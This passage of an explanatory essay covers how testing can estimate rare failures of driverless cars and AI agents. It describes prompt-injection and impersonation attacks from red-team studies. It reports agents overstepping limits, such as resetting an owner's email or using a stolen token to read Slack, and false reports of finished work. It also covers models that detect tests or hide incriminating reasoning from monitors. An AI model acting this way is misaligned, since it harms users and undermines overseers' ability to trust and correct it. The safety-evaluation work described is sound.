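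Driverless cars have not yet covered enough miles for a reliable comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. At the national human rate used by Kalra and Paddock, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 2.4 deaths would be expected in 220 million miles and 3.0 in 271 million. Over the longer distance, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 21% chance of one death or none, and a fleet half as deadly would have a 19% chance of three or more. Even if there were no deaths over that distance, the $3/n$ rule would exclude only rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate. These figures are rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

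Waymo offers indirect evidence from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths in the kinds of crashes human drivers cause. They are not evidence about deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because a collection of human crashes contains nothing like the Cruise case.

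### A good average with a persistent defect in it

The crash record is compatible with the school-bus violations because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the number of crashes. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 100 passes would add an expected 0.1 to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and the reduction would still be 82%. The mandatory scenarios in DGITM's guide are meant for this sort of case.

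The average also combines many versions of the software. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles, which is 7% of the total. If that release had been as dangerous as human drivers in every respect, it would have caused about four serious crashes, and the overall reduction would still have been about 88%. Waymo combines its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for a statistical comparison. The comparison excludes freeways, so it could not have detected the construction-zone defect.

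A rare defect can remain after a repair because confirming that the repair worked takes many encounters. Showing at 95% confidence that repaired cars illegally pass fewer than one school bus in 10,000 requires 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, the whole fleet would need ten weeks to reach that number. Waymo began installing its fix six days after deciding to deploy it. It was probably right not to wait, since the faulty version would have stayed on the road for ten more weeks of the school term. Simulation could have supplied the missing encounters if it reproduced the situations that led cars to pass buses illegally, but it could not have shown how often a remote assistant would answer "No".

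## Does an AI agent have an operating domain that tests can cover?

Waymo can publish a meaningful crash rate because its cars drive in a limited number of mapped cities, traffic rules change slowly, and crashes leave damage behind. Developers of general-purpose AI agents have none of these advantages.

Developers could still define an operating domain for an agent, as Khlaaf (2023) proposed for AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argued that nobody could evaluate the risks of general-purpose models while developers left the conditions of use undefined, because the models had too many applications. Testers cannot list every situation a self-driving car might meet, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, but the car's domain lets them rule out most of them. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses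 little more than the destination, whereas an agent's user can ask for a tax return and then a database repair, and both are normal use.

A car's surroundings also obey physics. Engineers can measure how much a wet road lengthens the braking distance and use the result in every simulation. Software has no comparable laws. A command that clears out temporary files on one computer may delete the only copy of the accounts on another, and a supplier can suddenly change what a tool does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that a simulated environment cannot reproduce every side effect on outside systems. For agents in transport, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) recommends defining the domain by the versions of the model and its tools, as well as by geography and weather. Under that definition, a supplier's update to a tool can take an agent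 outside its domain even if the agent does nothing new.

### Unnoticed harm and unfinished tasks

Testers must be able to recognise failures to estimate a failure rate. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why this is hard with agents. A request can have several acceptable answers, so testers cannot simply compare the result with an expected one. An ordinary program often stops with an error message when something goes wrong, but an agent may carry on, and the effects of an early mistake may appear only many steps later. The field also has no accepted standard for how much testing is enough.

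People may disagree about the cause of a suspected AI incident even when the harm is obvious, whereas investigators of a car crash at least know that two objects collided. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a statement in which Amazon denied that an AI coding bot had taken down its cloud service, AWS.

A car in trouble can usually stop by the roadside. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. Outside the operating domain, the safety guarantees no longer hold, and the system must move to a state of minimal risk. But for many tasks, stopping does not minimize risk. An agent that stops halfway through moving 10,000 customer records between databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Database engineers can often prevent this with transactions, which take effect completely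 or not at all. However, a transaction can't recall emails the agent has already sent to those customers, so somebody has to work out what a safe stop means for each kind of task.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Better definitions and logs would help with all of these problems, but they would not supply a stable operational profile. Children run into the road without knowing whether a car's software is weak at detecting them, whereas people who plant instructions in web pages and emails look for an agent's weaknesses and deliberately exploit them.

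Suppose that an agent obeys a malicious instruction in only one of every million possible wordings. An attacker who can run the same agent tries wordings at random. The chance of finding at least one that works in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n ,$$

which is 63% after a million tries and 95% after three million. At ten tries a second, three million take three and a half days. This is also the number of clean runs that a tester needs to show, by the $3/n$ rule, that the weakness is no more common than one in a million. An attacker can therefore afford roughly the same search as the tester, and needs to succeed only once.

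The attacker can then reuse the wording. If it works nine times out of ten, the next thousand emails that contain it cause about 900 failures. Let $\theta_0$ be the failure rate in ordinary use, $a$ the share of inputs that come from the attacker, and $f^*$ the failure probability on the attacker's best input. The overall rate is

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a f^* .$$

With $\theta_0$ at one in a million and $f^*$ at 90%, an attacker who sends one email in every thousand raises the rate to about 900 per million. One malicious email in 900,000 would double the rate from one to two per million. The developer can measure $\theta_0$ before release, but $a$ depends on how many people decide to attack and how often.

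This calculation assumes that particular wordings trigger the weakness. If the agent instead failed at random once in a million times, whatever the email contained, repeating a successful attack would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of working. The evidence suggests that attackers can exploit many weaknesses repeatedly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several families of models.

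At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 600 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as a new success, and there were probably far fewer than 8,648 distinct weaknesses. Participants also saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their figures as real-world attack frequencies.

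Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that its own versions of four published attack techniques all failed against the latest browser agents. But the published descriptions often lacked the exact wording that had made the original attacks effective. Resistance also varied by domain, and attackers can invent new techniques.

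One email can reach a million AI agents in an afternoon. Self-driving cars can be attacked too, for example with a misleading sticker on a stop sign, but the attacker has to go to the sign, and the sticker affects only the cars that pass it.

### "Agents of Chaos"

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the underlying model. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any shell command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

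One researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset the owner's whole email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. Another researcher invented an urgent problem and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. A different agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it. A researcher also told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they continued doing so for at least nine days.

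In the most instructive attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. If they had stopped earlier, they might have concluded that Ash could not be fooled by impersonation.

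Each of these cases proves that these agents can fail in a particular way, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues say that they were not trying to estimate a rate. They followed whatever looked promising and did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their results. The attacks that failed, such as more than 14 variations of a fake administrator command, do not show that attacks of that kind can never succeed against these agents.

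The set-up also limits how far the findings apply. OpenClaw was at an early stage, its scheduling often failed, and few owners would knowingly give strangers access to an agent with an unrestricted shell. A developer who fixed the false-name problem by checking user IDs everywhere would remove that weakness but would learn little about how many others remained.

### What share of real use does a benchmark represent?

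The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world. Part of the gap comes from poor measurement. For instance, a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts that don't work elsewhere.

Good scores may also fail to carry over to real use. Models that researchers fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. Researchers also found that small changes in wording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, can defeat safety training. These examples come from chatbots, but Bengio and colleagues find similar limitations in tests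 of agents.

The benchmark in *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to real work than most. It has 15 tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting, each set in a simulated workplace with 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar. Yang and colleagues built 180 attacks around these tasks and ran each attack once on each of 12 models. In two thirds of the attacks, somebody with access to the workspace plants instructions or scripts for the agent to find. In the rest, the user unknowingly asks the agent to run a script that an attacker controls.

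| Model | Planted material (120 attacks) | Script the user asked for (60 attacks) | All 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 85% | 28% |
| Average of the 12 models | 23% | 78% | 41% |

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Claude Opus 5 looks far safer than GPT-6 Astra when a third of the attacks use a script that the user asked for. If only one in 20 did, the same results would mean that attacks succeed about 6% of the time against Opus 5 and 4% against Astra, reversing the ranking. Nobody knows the real mix, and attackers would change it as soon as they learned which kind worked.

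Some of the zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that never opens the planted file passes the test. In one category, GPT-6 Astra read the malicious instructions in only about five of 30 runs. With no successful attacks in five attempts, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

No figure exists for the share of real use that the benchmark represents. Yang and colleagues chose five tasks from each profession by difficulty, not by how often people give such work to agents, and they acknowledge that covering three professions limits how far the results generalise. Every run contains an attack, whereas most real tasks presumably don't. The benchmark is good evidence that these models have particular weaknesses, and a developer can use it to check whether a new defence helps. But its results cannot show how often a law firm's agent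 will leak a client's secrets.

It does show why the firm might not notice a leak. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best average score on the tasks, but a third of the attacks on it succeeded. A user who judged it by the finished valuation or memo would often have been satisfied.

### Making the domain smaller

If an open-ended domain is too large to test, a developer can build an agent that does less. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) specifies such an agent's domain by its permitted actions, the subjects it deals with, safety rules, applicable regulations and its degree of independence. The paper's example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or pass a case to a person. It may not approve loans or make trades, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

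A developer can enforce some of these limits more reliably than others. Ordinary software can block a trade by checking the requested action against a list, but it cannot reliably block every sentence from which a customer might guess that the bank has filed a report. Telling the model to keep the report secret makes disclosure less likely, but Tuan and Sanyal note that a model may ignore such instructions in unusual or hostile conditions.

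Even a narrow domain is hard to test completely. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from a formal description of each industry's rules. These scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented customers. In a trial they describe at a Vietnamese bank, an agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Restricting the agent's actions would not have prevented these misses, because an agent is always permitted to do nothing.

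Permissions must be narrow as well as few. Permission to run scripts, for example, covers almost anything that the user's account allows. Developers also have to consider every route by which information can leave. In APEX-Harm, agents often refused to email secrets to outsiders but put them in shared folders or calendar entries that the attacker could read. Software that blocked all email to people outside the company would not have prevented those leaks. Systems such as CaMeL, which Yang and colleagues mention, go further by controlling which information may flow into which tool.

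Restrictions that limit the harm an agent can do also prevent it from doing some useful tasks, as Bengio and colleagues say of sandboxing, which cuts the agent off from the outside world.

### A refund agent with a cap

The small shop whose agent handles 100 refund requests a day can accept that drawback. Suppose the agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and has only one tool that can change anything, which sends a refund request to a payment service. The payment service is an ordinary program that pays only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and only to the card that paid for it. It limits total refunds on each order to the order's price or $200, whichever is lower, and refunds across all orders to $4,000 in any 24 hours. Everything else waits for a member of staff.

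| Claim | Kind of claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never refunds more than $200 on an order | Absence | The payment service rejects larger amounts |
| Refunds never exceed $4,000 in 24 hours | Absence | The payment service keeps the total |
| Refunds never go to another card | Absence | The payment service accepts no other destination |
| The agent never deletes a customer's records | Absence | None of its tools can do so |
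| The agent pays undeserved refunds fewer than once in 10,000 requests | Rate | 30,000 realistic test requests without an error |
| The agent never misinforms a customer about the right to return goods | Absence | Nothing, because it writes its own replies |

The first four claims are provable because they don't depend on what the model does. In the earlier formula, the failure probability $f_i$ is zero in every situation, so the shares $p_i$ don't matter, even if an attacker changes them. The developer can establish these claims by inspecting the payment service and the agent's access rights, without running the model.

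Engineers still have to inspect the payment service carefully. If two refund requests arrive at the same moment, a badly written service may check both against the daily total before adding either. The agent must not be able to change the service's settings or edit a file that contains the limits, the way the OpenClaw agents could edit their instructions. But the service is small and does the same thing every time, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct.

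Suppose that someone finds a story that persuades the agent every time, and posts it online. Each person who uses it must first buy something, and gets back at most the price of that order while keeping the goods. The shop can pay out at most $4,000 in wrong refunds before the staff check the accounts the next morning, or $28,000 if they check once a week. Once the fraud has used up the day's limit, honest customers have to wait for staff to handle their refunds, but these delays also alert the staff that something is wrong.

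Making refunds reversible reduces the loss further. If the payment service holds each refund for a day before sending the money, staff who spot the fraud in time can cancel the payments. The agent can also stop safely again, because a refund either goes through or does not, and if the agent fails halfway, the request stays in the queue.

The rate claim still needs testing with requests that resemble the shop's real ones, such as replays of past conversations. At 100 requests a day, 30,000 requests are 300 days of business. The limits also help here by capping the cost of each error. If the agent wrongly pays one request in 1,000, the shop loses at most $20 a day on average. An owner who accepts that loss needs 3,000 test runs without an error instead of 30,000. The result will hold only until somebody posts a story that tricks the agent into paying.

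## Can tests predict how often a model will misbehave after release?

The owner of a refund agent can test it on the shop's past conversations, because next month's requests will mostly resemble last month's. OpenAI does something similar with ChatGPT, using a method its researchers call deployment simulation. Before releasing a new model, they take real conversations that users had with an earlier one, let the new model write the next reply, and count how often that reply is bad. After release, they can make the same count on the new model's real replies to check the forecast.

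### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. An automated audit also searched for kinds of misbehaviour not on the list.

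Car testers had to list situations and estimate how common each one is. A random sample of real conversations already contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, so testers don't have to estimate the operational profile separately. However, the sample leaves out ChatGPT business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. Preliminary experiments with longer simulations didn't produce meaningfully better forecasts.

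For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules before they looked at any results from real use. However, they improved the simulation after the model's release, so these forecasts were not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's system cards usually report how a model does on hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, giving 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' misses were on extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the scores could not show a change.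 On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

A developer learns which real changes were large only after release, but can see the simulated changes beforehand. In the published figures, the simulated change was at least a factor of 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12. A large simulated change in disallowed content is therefore worth acting on.

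Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
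|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating something that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast was that this behaviour would almost disappear. Instead it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

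These are rates per reply, but users may care about the chance that something goes wrong during a whole conversation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) assesses the failure probability of a whole conversation separately from the rate of an event per response. At 35.2 per 100,000 replies, a conversation of 20 replies has about a 0.7% chance of containing calculator hacking, if the replies are independent. Users who often ask for sums will presumably see it more than those who ask for poems.

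Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score under the registered rule was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The 8 out of 11 somewhat overstates the simulation's accuracy, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. The simulation was more accurate than rate estimates based on hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers don't count this result as a confirmed prediction, because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

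### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let $r$ be the real rate of some misbehaviour with GPT-5.4, $s_{\text{new}}$ the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and $s_{\text{old}}$ the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Then

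$$\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{r}\times\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}} .$$

Both $s_{\text{new}}$ and $r$ involve the same model and conversations, so their ratio reflects only the test environment. The other ratio reflects only the change in conversations. If the environment halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

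The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used for simulated replies generated them differently from the software serving real users. They have since fixed this, and if they are right about the cause, later forecasts should have fewer very large errors.

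The change in conversations may matter more in future. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and people used them in similar ways. A model with new abilities will attract new requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work for such a model. Even while a single model was in service, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers therefore now favour sampling the most recent conversations. OpenAI mentioned the same drift in traffic as a limitation when it used the method before releasing GPT-5.5.

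The same grader counts misbehavior before and after release, so checking the forecast against real use does not reveal the grader's errors. For several kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model knew, so a model that reasons less openly would seem better behaved.

### How rare a misbehaviour can the simulation find?

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a misbehaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

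Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than counting a familiar one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations they sampled after release. They set their detection threshold at about one in 35,000 conversations (0.003%), because a misbehaviour that common would be expected to appear 20 times in the sample and would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new kind of misbehaviour above that threshold.

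The threshold depends on the assumption about the audit, which only one case supports. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when researchers later simulated that model's release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and a subtler misbehaviour could appear ten times without the audit detecting it.

### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

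A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Tests built from real conversations contain few of the usual signs, such as exam-style questions, and Williams and colleagues measured how much harder this makes them to recognise. They gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 full conversations and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for any thoughts about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

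| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% |
| The reasoning says that this is an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% |
| The reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% |

On all three measures, the simulation was far closer to real use than the traditional tests were. The 5% of real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. But these results come from chats, and it is harder to keep agents from detecting a test.

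### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

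To measure realism, the researchers showed a language model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in simulation were also close to its real ones.

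By September 2026, OpenAI was using the method on a much stronger model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor checked the runs for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

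That difference is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessors' to contain incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced suspicions don't explain the difference. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company and cautions against using it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the agent differently.

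### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts picked the better behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion study, OpenAI found the forecasts weakest for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where use has changed most since the WildChat chats were collected. An outside auditor can therefore get a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but very little idea of how an agent will.

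### Extrapolating from near misses

When a test finds no failures, the $3/n$ rule gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply if the user sent the same words again, because its replies are partly random. Each prompt therefore has a probability $p$ of producing the bad behaviour. Testers can calculate $p$ directly for one particular reply from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, or estimate it for a broader behaviour by sampling many replies. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

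$$\psi = -\log(-\log p) ,$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score higher than $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that for the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b .$$

This is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

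$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a} .$$

The corresponding probability is $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has a probability above $10^{-8}$ of producing instructions for a poison, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points alone, which gives $a \approx -3.32$ and $b \approx -14.3$. The last three rows of the table extend this line.

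| One prompt in | Score | Probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% |

The probabilities, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −8, −4, −2, −1 and −½, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no bad reply. But if the line holds, the worst of 100,000 prompts from users will produce a bad reply about one time in ten.

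Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with prompts asking for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test that counted any reply containing a telltale keyword also gave accurate forecasts.

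In these experiments, the deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of prompts, but a forecast on that scale is hard to check. They also assumed that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if people adapted their attacks to the model.

### When a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test

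*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two conditions for the forecast to work. The line through the highest test scores must stay straight out to the rarest prompts in real use, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will have the highest scores after release.

The line can bend even when there is only one kind of prompt. If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. A kind of prompt missing from the test is a worse problem, because the test scores don't reveal it. Suppose that in the example above, one prompt in 50,000 is written in an unusual style that makes the model comply 90% of the time. The chance of including at least one such prompt is 2% for the 1,000 test prompts and 86% for 100,000 prompts in real use. The developer sees a straight line and forecasts 10% for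 the worst prompt, but the true figure is probably 90%. A better formula wouldn't help, because scores on ordinary prompts may carry no information about the unusual ones. A Good–Turing estimate could indicate that unseen kinds of prompt exist, but not how the model would respond to them.

Schwarzer and Niekum write the error for the highest score in real use as

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G .$$

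Here $T$ is random noise from fitting a line to a few points, $C$ comes from the bend in the tail, and $G$ comes from missing kinds of prompt. With the standard fitting method, the noise usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. Missing kinds of prompt can only make the forecast too low, because $G$ is never negative.

They found such errors with prompts from real users, taken from WildChat and marked as toxic by its creators. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the set of prompts representing real use was only about eight times the size of the test set.

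Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with forecasts too low in only 34% of cases. The prompts may explain the difference. The researchers generated all their prompts about each substance by giving another model a single instruction, so their test set probably contained every important kind of prompt. Real users write in far more varied ways. The result with real users is more relevant to a model about to go on general release, so its developer should treat an extrapolated figure as likely to be too low.

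### Training a model to fail predictably

A forecaster can learn about rare prompts from common ones only if the model treats them in related ways, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They fit the line to the small set, measure how far its prediction is from the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

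This training could improve the forecasts by making the model worse. If a forecast is too low, raising the model's risk of failure on the test prompts improves the forecast just as well as lowering the risk on the rare prompts. In a trial without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's score.

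The researchers tested the new method on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. About one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, and so its typical error by a factor of nearly 8. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6. Both kinds of training made the worst attack practically useless. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method improved the forecast more than ordinary training only after the researchers added a separate correction to the forecast.

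On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left the replies normal, improved the forecast in 33 of 40 cases, and reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The training also needs a collection of prompts as large and varied as the real use it represents. A developer with such a collection could test the model on all of it, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when someone needs many forecasts from small test sets. The method can straighten the tail for rare kinds of prompt that appear in the training collection, but there is no evidence that it does so for kinds missing from the collection.

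Training a model against a score can also make the score less reliable. This score was based only on the first word of the reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

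Importance sampling, which car testers use to concentrate on dangerous traffic, can also estimate how often a language model gives harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe copy of a model by shifting its internal activations away from refusing. The copy often gives harmful replies, and the researchers weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of harm of about one in 10,000 for a given prompt. Sampling the original model directly takes 10 to 20 times as many samples.

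Their results show that testing one reply per prompt can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

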